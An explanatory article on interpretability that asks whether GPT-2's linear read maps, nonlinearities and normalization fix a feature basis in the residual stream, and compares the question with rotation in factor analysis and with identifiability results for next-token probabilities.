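# Whether a network's later layers single out a feature basis: linear readouts, nonlinearities and change of basis

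## How later layers read a transformer's internal state

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind present-day language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, computes a score for every token that might come next. To do this, it keeps a list of numbers for each token position, which each layer updates. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Much of their work starts from the idea that a property of the text, such as being written in French, corresponds to a direction in the space of all such lists. But one can split the same list along many different sets of directions, and the list alone does not determine which set is right. The way later layers use the list could show which directions matter, but whether it does depends on the operations those layers use to read it.

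### Vectors, bases and invertible matrices

A list of d numbers is a vector, and when d = 2 it can be drawn as a point in the plane. For example, x = (3, 1) is the point three steps to the right of the origin and one step up. A basis is a set of directions whose multiples add up to each vector in exactly one way. The horizontal and vertical axes form a basis of the plane, and so do the slanted arrows b₁ = (1, 1) and b₂ = (1, −1). Since x = 2b₁ + b₂, the same point has coordinates (2, 1) in the slanted basis.

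A matrix turns one vector into another. Each row yields one output number, its dot product with the vector, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The matrix A with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) turns (3, 1) into (2, 1), so it computes the slanted coordinates from the ordinary ones. A is invertible, meaning a second matrix, A⁻¹, undoes it. A matrix that squashes the whole plane onto a line has no inverse, because it sends many points to the same spot. Like A, every invertible matrix describes a change of basis, and rotations are the special case that also preserves lengths, angles and handedness.

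Whether each coordinate has a clear meaning can depend on the choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two features of the input stored in a plane, one along each axis, so that each coordinate represents one feature. If the plane is rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate responds to both features, and inspecting the coordinates one at a time no longer reveals a clear meaning for each. The two feature directions are still at right angles, however, and rotating back restores the original exactly.

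### The residual stream

The running example here is GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards but has been studied closely by interpretability researchers. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, uses vectors of width 768, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Each head works in 64 dimensions, and each layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the vector width.

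At every token position, GPT-2 small starts from a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of a learned embedding for the token and another for its position in the text. Each layer then adds two more vectors, one from its attention heads and one from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part that contains the neurons. This running sum is called the residual stream, and no layer overwrites it. After the last layer, it is the sum of 26 vectors: the two embeddings and the 24 attention and MLP outputs.

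Most later work has adopted the interpretation of this arrangement in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and writes by multiplying the result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Information that one layer writes stays in the sum until a later component writes its negative. The paper reports hints of such removal in trained models, such as neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

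### One block, step by step

A block is one layer's attention heads followed by its MLP. The table lists the steps of the GPT-2 block in the order given in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, 2026). In the table, xᵢ is the residual stream at position i as it enters the block, and the attention rows describe a single head. A step is linear if scaling or adding its inputs scales or adds its outputs in the same way. The trained maps inside the block also add constant vectors (biases), which the table omits because they don't affect the argument.

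| Step | What the model computes | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | uᵢ = LN(xᵢ) | No, because of one division |
| Query, key and value maps | qᵢ = W_Q uᵢ, kᵢ = W_K uᵢ, vᵢ = W_V uᵢ | Yes |
| Attention scores | sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64 | No: a product of two linear readings |
| Softmax | aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) | No |
| Weighted sum of values | rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ | Yes, for fixed weights aᵢⱼ |
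| Output map | yᵢ = xᵢ + W_O rᵢ, summed over the 12 heads | Yes |
| Second normalization | tᵢ = LN(yᵢ) | No, because of one division |
| MLP input map | gᵢ = W_in tᵢ | Yes |
| Activation function | hᵢ = GELU(gᵢ) | No |
| MLP output map | new xᵢ = yᵢ + W_out hᵢ | Yes |
| After block 12: final normalization | fᵢ = LN(xᵢ) | No, because of one division |
| Unembedding | logitsᵢ = W_U fᵢ | Yes |

The normalization step, LayerNorm, subtracts from the vector the average of its 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the average is a fixed linear map, and that one can fold the gains and biases into the next matrix. That leaves the division, which is nonlinear because the standard deviation depends on the vector. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2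 small works out who receives something in a sentence, similarly splits the step into a nonlinear function followed by a learned linear map.

In an attention head, the score sᵢⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, where j is at most i. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then mixes the value vectors according to these weights and adds the result to the stream at position i. Attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between positions. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, a 2024 tutorial, shows that if the weights are frozen at the values they took on some text, the rest of the head is linear. The value and output maps then act as a single 768-by-768 matrix, W_O W_V, with rank at most 64. Apart from normalization, the information a head moves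 is therefore a linear function of the stream, and the head's nonlinearity is in the weights that determine how much it takes from each position.

The MLP's activation function, GELU, sits between W_in and W_out, so those two matrices cannot be multiplied into one. GELU multiplies each number g by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below g. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out close to zero. It acts on each of the 3,072 entries separately.

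The read maps W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in and, at the end of the network, the unembedding W_U are the matrices that take the stream into a component. The write maps W_O and W_out put results back into the stream, and the token embedding does the same at the start. (GPT-2 uses one matrix for both the token embedding and the unembedding.) Each row w of a read map is a reading direction, whose dot product with the normalized stream is a single number. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 2,304 rows in its query, key and value maps and 3,072 in its MLP input map. That makes 64,512 reading directions over the 12 layers, plus 50,257 in the unembedding, all acting on a space of 768 dimensions.

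*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University computer science site, argues that calling the residual stream linear means less than people often assume. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the stream halfway through the network. The final state would be the old one plus v only if every later sublayer produced the same output as before, and they do not, since their inputs have changed. Beginning with a matrix multiplication does not make a function linear. The running sum does not guarantee much by itself either, since one can also write a network without residual connections as a sum over layers, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the rest.

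The objection is correct, so "linear reading" can mean only that each component's first operation on the stream, after normalization, is multiplication by a matrix. The rest of the component's computation can be arbitrarily nonlinear. But the note goes too far for GPT-2 when it denies that MLPs write linearly on the ground that a normalization follows the output matrix. In GPT-2 the normalization comes before the sublayer, as Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro describe, so the vector that the MLP adds to the stream is a linear function of its 3,072 activations, plus a constant bias. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) is also imprecise for GPT-2, because it assumes that the unembedding acts linearly on the last residual stream, which leaves out the final normalization.

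### Feature directions, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the working assumption of much of the field, which is that each feature, meaning some property of the input, has its own direction in the stream's vector space. When several features are present, the network represents them by adding up their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The step from feature values to vector is therefore linear, although the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text.

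In symbols, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, or x = Dz for short. The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the feature directions, the matrix D with these vectors as its columns is the dictionary, and the list of coefficients z is the code. If D has 768 columns that form a basis, every x has exactly one code.

768 columns are probably too few. The first six layers of GPT-2 small contain 18,432 neurons, and any information from them that reaches the last six layers at the same position must pass through 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues call a representation that holds more features than it has dimensions superposition. The feature directions cannot then all be at right angles, so measuring the strength of one feature picks up some of the others, an effect known as interference. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single procedure can recover every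 feature's value to within a stated error. Under this definition, the rotated pair from earlier is not in superposition, even though its coordinates look muddled.

Three features in a plane show how this works. Their directions have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to one another, and their strengths are zero or positive. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the dot products of x with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, add that the method fails if all three features are present in equal strength, because the three directions cancel and x is zero, just as it is when no feature is present. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, with few present at once.

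The example also shows that an overcomplete dictionary, one with more columns than the space has dimensions, does not determine a unique code for x. Adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves x unchanged. Researchers need a further rule to choose one code, and they usually prefer codes with few nonzero entries.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a dictionary together with a way of finding such codes. It computes a code z = ReLU(Ux + b) and then a reconstruction x̂ = Dz + c, where U, D, b and c are learned and z usually has far more entries than x. Training penalizes both the squared distance between x and x̂ and codes with many active entries. Researchers then take the columns of D as candidate feature directions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses the columns this way. It presents a method for describing these directions in words, and also adds them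 to the stream to change what a model does.

The columns of D are only candidate features. The researcher chooses how many there are, and an SAE will produce a dictionary whether or not the network has features of the assumed kind. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The standard training objective contains only x, its reconstruction and the sparsity of the code, so it has no term that refers to later layers.

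Do later layers give a reason to prefer one set of feature directions over another? They seem a natural place to look for an independent check, since they use the information in the residual stream. However, they read the stream through matrices, and Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that rotating the stream and all the matrices around it together would not change the model's behaviour. The layers also contain nonlinear operations, namely the division in each normalization before the matrices and the softmax and GELU after them.

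## The argument that linear reading leaves the feature basis open

The fact that one can rotate the stream and the matrices around it together is the core of a longer argument:

1. Every component takes its input from the residual stream by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and adds its output back through another matrix.
2. Adjusting those matrices can cancel any invertible change to the stream.
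3. If two networks compute the same function, nothing in the computation favours the axes of one over the axes of the other.
4. Later layers therefore give no reason to prefer one set of feature directions.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand, because the two are about different things that can change independently. The premises are about the coordinate axes for the network's 768 numbers, and the conclusion is about the directions into which a researcher splits a given vector.

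### Changing the coordinates

Let W be a read map and A an invertible matrix. Since A⁻¹ undoes A,

Wx = (WA⁻¹)(Ax).

A network that stores Ax instead of x, and reads it with WA⁻¹ instead of W, gets the same output. For example, let x = (3, 1) and let A be the shear matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that Ax = (4, 1). If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), it maps x to (5, 8). The inverse A⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so WA⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (3, −4), and it maps (4, 1) to (5, 8) as well.

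For this to work in a whole network, the stream has to arrive as Ax, so the write maps must change too. Leave normalization aside for the moment, and suppose that a layer turns x into x + Vf(Wx), where V is its write map and f is whatever happens between reading and writing. Now multiply the initial embedding by A, replace every W by WA⁻¹ and replace every V by AV. If the new network's stream is Ax when it enters the layer, then on leaving the layer it is

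Ax + AVf(WA⁻¹Ax) = A(x + Vf(Wx)),

which is A times the old network's stream at the same point. The same step applies at every later layer, and at the end the adjusted unembedding W_U A⁻¹ produces the original logits.

The proof holds for any function f, including GELU or an entire attention head that combines readings from many positions. Because f acts only on the readings Wx, which the change of basis leaves unchanged, the nonlinearities inside the MLPs and attention heads do not fix the stream's coordinates. This is easy to forget when people shorten the argument to "only nonlinearities can make a direction special".

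Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, give this as the reason not to expect individual stream coordinates to have special meaning. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a precise version for an idealized class of networks that contains every such rewrite. They show that if no stream coordinate is a fixed linear combination of the others across the inputs, then for almost every choice of A, no coordinate of the new network is a multiple of any coordinate of the old one. This follows because coordinate i of Ax is r·x, where r is row i of A. If r·x equals a multiple of one old coordinate on every input, r must have a single nonzero entry, and a typical invertible matrix has no such row.

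A feature direction v in the old stream becomes Av in the new one, while a reading direction w becomes wA⁻¹. As *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) notes, the product of the two stays the same, so the effect of a feature on a reading does not depend on the coordinates, but the angle between the two directions can change. In the example above, let v and w both be (0, 1). The shear moves v to (1, 1) but leaves w at (0, 1), so they are now 45 degrees apart, although their product is still 1.

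Even in fixed coordinates, the direction that represents a feature need not be the direction used to read it. The same paper gives an example with two hidden units, h₁ = 10b + f and h₂ = −b + f, where b is the background of an image and f the foreground. The foreground's feature direction is (1, 1), but a linear readout of f alone has to cancel the background, which requires the weights (1/11, 10/11).

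Elhage and colleagues also tried the rewrite on a trained transformer with 200 million parameters, using a simplified normalization that works the same way in every rotated basis. They multiplied a random rotation or its transpose into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The test loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation, and the average increase was far smaller than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. The algebra guarantees that the loss stays the same up to rounding error, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of rounding.

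Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla compared vision models. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the comparison showed that vision transformers matched one another well when a linear map or a rotation between them was allowed, but gave little evidence that their individual coordinates matched. This would be expected if the function a network computes leaves its coordinates open and each training run arrives at its own set.

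### Whether the premises hold in a trained transformer

GPT-2 has no strictly linear readers, because a normalization comes before every read map. A shear changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, which changes the number the normalization divides by, and no fixed adjustment of W can compensate for that. This restricts the permitted changes of basis roughly to O(d), the rotations and reflections. The claim by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah that any full-rank transformation is permitted is therefore too broad for an ordinary transformer, although their experiment used only rotations. Still, a rotation can mix all 768 coordinates, so normalization considerably narrows the choice of basis without giving any coordinate a meaning.

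One might also object to adjusting the weights, because somebody who studies GPT-2 small has one particular set of matrices, and it seems irrelevant that others would have worked as well. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, agrees that a released model has a single fixed coordinate frame. In a small MLP, Han rotated a hidden vector together with the matrix applied to it, and the output stayed the same to within about 10⁻¹⁴, whereas rotating the vector alone changed the function.

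A larger experiment in the same paper had a more dramatic result but is harder to interpret. Han trained a language model of half a billion parameters to match the hidden states of a bigger model through a learned linear map, with no term in the objective for the outputs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 21 to over a million in each of three runs. Han attributes this to the hidden states moving to a new frame while the unembedding, which received no training signal, remained fitted to the old one. That may be right, but the objective also did nothing to preserve what the layers compute, so the damage could include changes that no adjustment of the unembedding would repair.

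The argument compares networks to separate properties that depend on the choice of coordinates from those that do not, and the objection about fixed weights misreads this purpose. "Coordinate 217 is large on French text" can be true of the original network and false of its rewrite, so it cannot follow from what the network computes. "Adding v to the stream raises this neuron's input by 2" holds in both, once v is replaced by Av in the rewrite, because (WA⁻¹)(Av) = Wv. A fixed W may amplify some directions and ignore others, and rewriting the network preserves those facts, so the argument does not imply that a trained network treats all directions alike.

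The remaining premise is about networks with the same function. Two programs can give the same answers by very different steps, so "same function" is in general a weak sense of "same computation". But this rewrite preserves much more than the outputs. Every query, key, value, attention weight and neuron activation keeps its exact value, because the network computes each one from readings that have not changed. Only the stream vectors and the matrices that read from or write to them change.

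Those differences can still matter for some purposes. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a rewrite that multiplies the stream by a different positive number at each depth. Normalization removes the scale before any component reads the stream, so the function stays the same. But the new network needs an extra multiplier on the path that carries the stream past each layer, and a standard transformer has no such part. The paper therefore claims that the function is the same, but not the architecture. The two versions also drift about 3 percent apart in bf16, a 16-bit number format, entirely from accumulated rounding. They match properly only in 32-bit arithmetic.

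GPT-2's shared embedding matrix imposes a similar restriction, even without normalization. Let the columns of E be the token embeddings, so that the unembedding is Eᵀ. After a change of coordinates A, the embedding is AE and the unembedding is EᵀA⁻¹. If the embeddings span the whole space, these are transposes of each other only when A⁻¹ = Aᵀ, which means that A is a rotation or reflection. After a shear, the network would have to store two separate matrices where GPT-2 stores one. A rotation needs no extra matrix, so the rotated network counts as equivalent to the original even under a fairly demanding notion of equivalence. A stricter notion could also count differences in rounding, the number of zeros in the weight matrices or the route that training took, and two networks related by a rotation can differ in any of these, but none of them is a difference in what a later layer receives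 from its read maps.

### Changing the dictionary

Now leave the network and its coordinates exactly as they are, and change only the description of x. For any invertible matrix M of the right size,

x = Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z).

The new dictionary is DM and the new code is M⁻¹z, so their product is still x. Both the old and new codes are the researcher's descriptions of x. A later component receives x itself, so its output F(x) is the same under either description, even if F is nonlinear.

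For example, let a be a direction for "animal" and c a direction for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. Text about another animal adds a to the stream, and text about a dog adds a + c. The dictionary could be {a, c} or {a, a + c}, where the second has a single entry for "dog". The matrix M that converts the first dictionary to the second has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its inverse turns the code (z₁, z₂) into (z₁ − z₂, z₂).

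| | Dictionary {a, c} | Dictionary {a, a + c} |
|---|---|---|
| Code for another animal, x = a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for a dog, x = a + c | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Weights of an "animal" readout | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Weights of a "dog" readout | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose a later layer has a reading direction w with w·a = 1 and w·c = 0, so that it detects animals of every kind. The readout's weight on each entry of a code is the dot product of w with the corresponding dictionary column. In the first dictionary the weights are (1, 0), because the first entry indicates whether there is an animal. In the second they are (1, 1), because the first entry now means "an animal other than a dog" and the readout must add the second entry to include dogs. The same w therefore has different weights in the two dictionaries, but the readout is 1 for a dog and 1 for a cat in both.

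M is the same matrix as the shear A from the earlier example, but a change of dictionary differs from a change of coordinates. With a = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1), the shear as a change of coordinates keeps a fixed and sends c to a + c, so the new feature directions match the second dictionary. It also sends the dog vector from a + c to 2a + c, which is the sum of the two new feature directions, so the dog's code is still (1, 1). In general Ax = (AD)z, so a change of coordinates transforms the stream and the dictionary together and leaves the code unchanged, whereas a change of dictionary keeps the stream and alters the code.

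*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) draws this distinction for sparse autoencoders. If one changes the stream's coordinates in a way the model's normalization permits, and changes the SAE's weights to match, the SAE produces the same code with the same error. Independently of that, one can shuffle the SAE's features, which only renumbers them. Replacing {a, c} with {a, a + c} is a larger change to the dictionary because it changes what the entries mean. Proving that the coordinates are free therefore does not show that the dictionary is free, although it is, for a simpler reason unrelated to linear reading.

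Researchers choose different dictionaries in cases like this one. The second dictionary needs one active entry for a dog where the first needs two, so a preference for sparsity can decide between them. According to work by Chanin and colleagues, summarized in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), this preference could drive SAEs to represent "animal except dog" and "dog". *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) instead builds a dictionary from "animal", "mammal minus animal", "cat minus mammal" and so on, because the sparsest description of a picture of a cat would otherwise be just "cat", with no record that a cat is an animal. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that a sufficiently efficient sparse dictionary is unique under certain conditions, but there too the choice comes from sparsity,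 not from later layers.

### The premise that connects later layers to a dictionary

Suppose the "animal" reading goes into a neuron that computes ReLU(w·x − ½). In the dictionary {a, c} this is ReLU(z₁ − ½). In {a, a + c}, with codes (y₁, y₂), it is ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − ½). Both formulas are exact on every input, and the first is shorter. To conclude that the first dictionary is the right one, a researcher has to assume that the dictionary should match the directions that the downstream computation treats as special, or that it should make the description of that computation as simple as possible. Without such an assumption, a ReLU gives no more reason to prefer one dictionary than a matrix does.

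Given the premise, nonlinearity does make a difference. If another matrix V followed W directly, then VW = (VN⁻¹)(NW) for any invertible N, so one could mix the rows of W using N and undo the mixing in V. The product VW would therefore give no reason to prefer the original rows to their mixtures. A ReLU between the two matrices rules out nearly all such mixing, because the ReLU of a sum is not generally the sum of the ReLUs.

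But a row of W is a reading direction, and one reading direction is not enough to choose between dictionaries. The "animal" neuron responds equally to a and to a + c, so it does not favour {a, c}. Add a "dog" neuron whose reading direction gives 0 on a and 1 on c. Then a drives only the "animal" neuron, c drives only the "dog" neuron, and a + c drives both. Given these same two neurons, someone who wants each feature to drive one neuron will choose {a, c}, while someone who wants one entry for each kind of thing in the text will choose {a, a + c}.

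The definition of a feature usually introduces the premise. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines a feature as a direction in activation space "with a specific function in the model". The essay treats the existence of such features as a strong hypothesis, since it implies that any mechanism in the network can be usefully broken down into them. A mechanism that is hard to express that way would count against the hypothesis.

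*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the research organisation Apollo Research, makes the premise explicit by separating features of the activations from features of the model. The former help to describe the statistics of x. The latter are those that the model's own computations use, and the essay suggests looking for them by asking which decomposition gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network. Its example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will learn one for each kind of object, because then only one entry is active at a time, where a colour-and-shape dictionary needs two. Nothing in the activations at that layer shows which description fits the later layers. (The two dictionaries in this example are not related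 by an invertible M, since blue square plus red circle equals red square plus blue circle. The stream vector is the same under both all the same.)

A commenter on the essay objected that a dictionary like this still finds the right features, only broken down differently from the way the model uses them. The reply was that one could say the same of the network's raw coordinates, which describe the activations perfectly. The commenter granted this, but answered that people learn far more from "red square" than from a raw coordinate, and that the choice between "red square" and separate entries for "red" and "square" is moot, because adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers should recover the effect of "red". The sum is correct, but exactness is no reason to prefer the composed dictionary, since the raw coordinates are exact too. The choice therefore rests on some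 standard of simplicity or usefulness that the stream does not supply.

There may also be no single dictionary that meets the standard. One attention head could look up facts about dogs in particular while an MLP neuron responds to animals of any kind. A description that is simple for the head could then be complicated for the neuron, so the same dictionary need not suit both, even though they read the same stream.

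### Rotation in factor analysis

Psychologists encountered the freedom to change dictionaries long before it became a pressing issue for neural networks. In 1931, L. L. Thurstone's *Multiple Factor Analysis* described a way to explain the correlations among many tests by a few underlying factors. Each test score is a sum of the person's standing on each factor, weighted by the test's "loading" on that factor. In one application, four factors accounted for the correlations among the interests of eighteen professions, and Thurstone identified them as interest in science, language, people and business.

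Thurstone pictured each test in a three-factor analysis as a point on the surface of a ball. The correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between their points, so the correlations fix the points relative to one another. Loadings also require three axes through the ball, and Thurstone wrote that the location of these axes is "arbitrary and not at all given by the ...".

In modern notation, the observed scores are ΛF plus noise, where Λ holds the loadings and F the factors, and ΛF = (ΛT)(T⁻¹F) for any invertible T. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) calls this rotational indeterminacy. It is the same change of dictionary as before, with the loadings as the dictionary and the factors as the code. Factor analysts had no later layers to examine, so they had to choose among these factorizations using the data or their own preferences.

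Thurstone proposed simple structure, which means choosing the axes that leave as many loadings as possible at zero. Under his 1947 rules, as given in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001), every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, every factor should have at least as many zero loadings as there are factors, and few tests should load on both factors in any pair. Thurstone was surprised by what he called "a storm of protest from the statisticians" (quoted in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng, 2020).

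The protest had a mathematical basis. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, every rotation fits the data equally well. The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked in 2009, if rotating the factors has no consequences, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Richard Gorsuch, in *Basic Factor Models*, calls the choice of simple structure "mathematically arbitrary", though widely used. Suitbert Ertel, in *Factor Analysis*, considers the principle mistaken from the beginning.

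Rohe and Zeng answer that the 1956 result depends on the Gaussian assumption. A cloud of points with independent Gaussian coordinates of equal spread looks the same from every angle. By a theorem of Maxwell's, no other distribution of independent variables has this property, so if the factors are independent but not Gaussian, the shape of the cloud carries information about their axes. Sparse factors are an example, because a variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, though not always, must have heavier tails than a Gaussian. When all the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, varimax, the most popular rotation method, recovers them up to their order and signs, given enough data. In 300,000 New York Times articles, the leading components formed streaks radiating from the origin, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes. *Towards Interpretable Deep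 Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that two Gaussian factors are enough to bring the ambiguity back.

The old objection was too sweeping, since the statistics of a code can favour one dictionary over its rotations. But this reply works only if the factors are independent. "Animal" and "dog" are not independent, because every dog is an animal. The entries of the other dictionary, "animal except dog" and "dog", are not independent either, because in this example they never occur together. So Rohe and Zeng's theorem does not apply to either description.

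A rule that favours zeros can also miss a simple structure that is known to exist. Thurstone built a test case from thirty imaginary boxes, computing 26 quantities from three basic measurements of each box. He recovered the three measurements by rotating the axes by hand. According to Browne, varimax and another standard method, direct quartimin, both fail on these data. Both methods work best when nearly every quantity depends on a single measurement, but only three of the 26 do. Recovering the right axes required knowing beforehand how Thurstone had made the boxes.

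## What linear readers do determine

Changing the coordinates or the dictionary does not change any reading Wx, so whatever follows from the readings alone does not depend on either choice. The readings determine a good deal about the stream, but they never determine a basis.

### The null space and the readable quantities

A read map W on a three-dimensional stream, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), maps x = (2, 3, 1) to (3, 4). Adding any multiple of n = (1, 1, −1) to x doesn't change the result. For example, x + 5n = (7, 8, −4) also maps to (3, 4). The multiples of n make up the null space of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero. A component whose only input is Wx therefore gives the same output when x moves along n, however nonlinear the rest of its computation is.

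W also determines which quantities are readable, meaning that a further linear map could compute them from Wx. Here x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃ and their difference, x₁ − x₂, are readable. x₃ alone is not readable, because it changes along n while Wx stays the same. In general, a linear quantity is readable exactly when it is constant along the null space of W.

None of this selects a basis. The map with rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) has the same null space and readable quantities as W, since each map's rows are linear combinations of the other's. W also doesn't fix a feature direction, because a and a + n give identical readings. It doesn't even fix the plane at right angles to n as the part that W reads, because a shear changes which directions are at right angles.

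In GPT-2 small, the value map of one attention head has 64 rows, so it maps at least 704 of the 768 dimensions to zero. Different heads can map different directions to zero, and an MLP input map has 3,072 rows, enough to cover the whole space. Only the direction (1, 1, …, 1) is certain to have no effect on any reader, because LayerNorm removes it when it subtracts the mean.

A map can also read a direction weakly, meaning that a step of length 1 along it produces a small but nonzero output. The size of that output, unlike whether it is zero, depends on the coordinates, because stretching the stream along the direction changes which step has length 1.

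### What next-token probabilities fix

The last reader is the unembedding, and a softmax turns its logits into probabilities. Write f(x) for the normalized final vector after a text x, and g(y) for the unembedding row of token y. For any reference token y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The softmax is nonlinear, but taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits, up to a constant added to all of them. The probabilities therefore determine many linear readings of f(x).

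*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2021 theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma to relate two models that give every next token the same probability after every text. Suppose both models have final vectors of width d, written f(x) and f′(x) for a text x. Suppose also that the first model meets a "diversity condition", meaning that its vectors f(x) span all d dimensions, and so do its unembedding differences g(y) − g(y₀). Then a single invertible matrix M gives f(x) = M f′(x) for every text x, and the inverse transpose of M relates the two models' unembedding differences.

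To prove this, we choose d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and stack these differences as the rows of a square matrix L. The same tokens give a matrix L′ in the second model. Equal probabilities mean that L f(x) = L′ f′(x) for every x, so f(x) = M f′(x) with M = L⁻¹L′. M is invertible because the vectors f(x) span the space.

So the last layers of two models with the same outputs can differ only by an invertible linear map. If the log-odds of French over English are a linear function of the last layer f in one model, they are also a linear function of the last layer f′ in the other.

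Marconato and colleagues also prove a version without the diversity condition, which covers models of different widths. In this version, only the parts of f and g that contribute to their product have to be related across models by a linear map, and the rest can differ in any way. For example, if the unembedding differences all lie in a plane in three-dimensional space, each f(x) can be at any height above that plane, even one that depends nonlinearly on the vector's component in the plane.

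Two trained models never agree exactly, though, and the theorem does not bound how far apart their representations can be when their probabilities are only close. Two models that fit the same data perfectly would agree, but Marconato and colleagues point out that a model of fixed width may be unable to do so. A softmax also rules out a perfect fit to real text, because it gives every sequence some probability and some sequences never occur. The theorem does not cover the middle of the network either, since f is the vector after the last layer.

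Trained models may also differ less than the theorem allows. Large distortions in the unread directions would dominate a plot of the main directions of variation, but such plots often show parallel differences between related words. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small in practice, and suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may keep them small.

### Recovering the last layer from outside

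Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these readings to extract weights from commercial models that they could only query. A model's logits, one per token in its vocabulary, are a linear function of a much shorter vector of width h, so every logit vector lies in the same h-dimensional subspace. An attacker who collects more than h logit vectors can find h by counting the directions in which they vary, and can also recover a matrix WG, where W is the unembedding and G is an unknown h-by-h matrix.

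The attack cost under $20 and recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models in this form, along with the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. To measure its accuracy on open models, Carlini and colleagues first had to find the G that best aligned the recovered matrix with the real one. The typical error was then at most 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2 × 10⁻² for a randomly initialized matrix.

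They also prove that no attack of this kind can recover W exactly, because another transformer with a different W gives the same outputs. They construct this transformer using the whole-network rewrite from the previous section, limited to rotations and reflections when the model has normalization. With LayerNorm, these must also map the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or its negative.

Normalization thus gives an attacker more information. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that normalization places the final vectors on a sphere, which the unembedding maps to an ellipsoid of logits. By fitting this ellipsoid, an attacker can narrow the unknown G from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one, which roughly halves the number of missing parameters.

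GPT-2 small was the only model whose width the attack got clearly wrong, at 757 instead of 768. At higher numerical precision, its final vectors do use all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen of them only slightly. The diversity condition therefore barely holds in GPT-2 small, and at limited precision these directions look the same as missing ones.

### The causal inner product

Researchers often compare two directions by the angle between them. Measuring an angle requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors into a number, and the ordinary dot product is only one such rule. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that an invertible change of the last layer can alter the angles given by the dot product while preserving every probability. The training objective depends only on the probabilities,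 so it gives no reason to expect these angles to be meaningful.

Their alternative starts from concepts that can vary independently. Language and gender can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word can't be changed in both ways at once. A causal inner product puts the unembedding directions of independent concepts at right angles. For gender, the unembedding direction is the shared direction of differences such as g("queen") − g("king"). It is a reading direction because its product with the final vector gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to scale.

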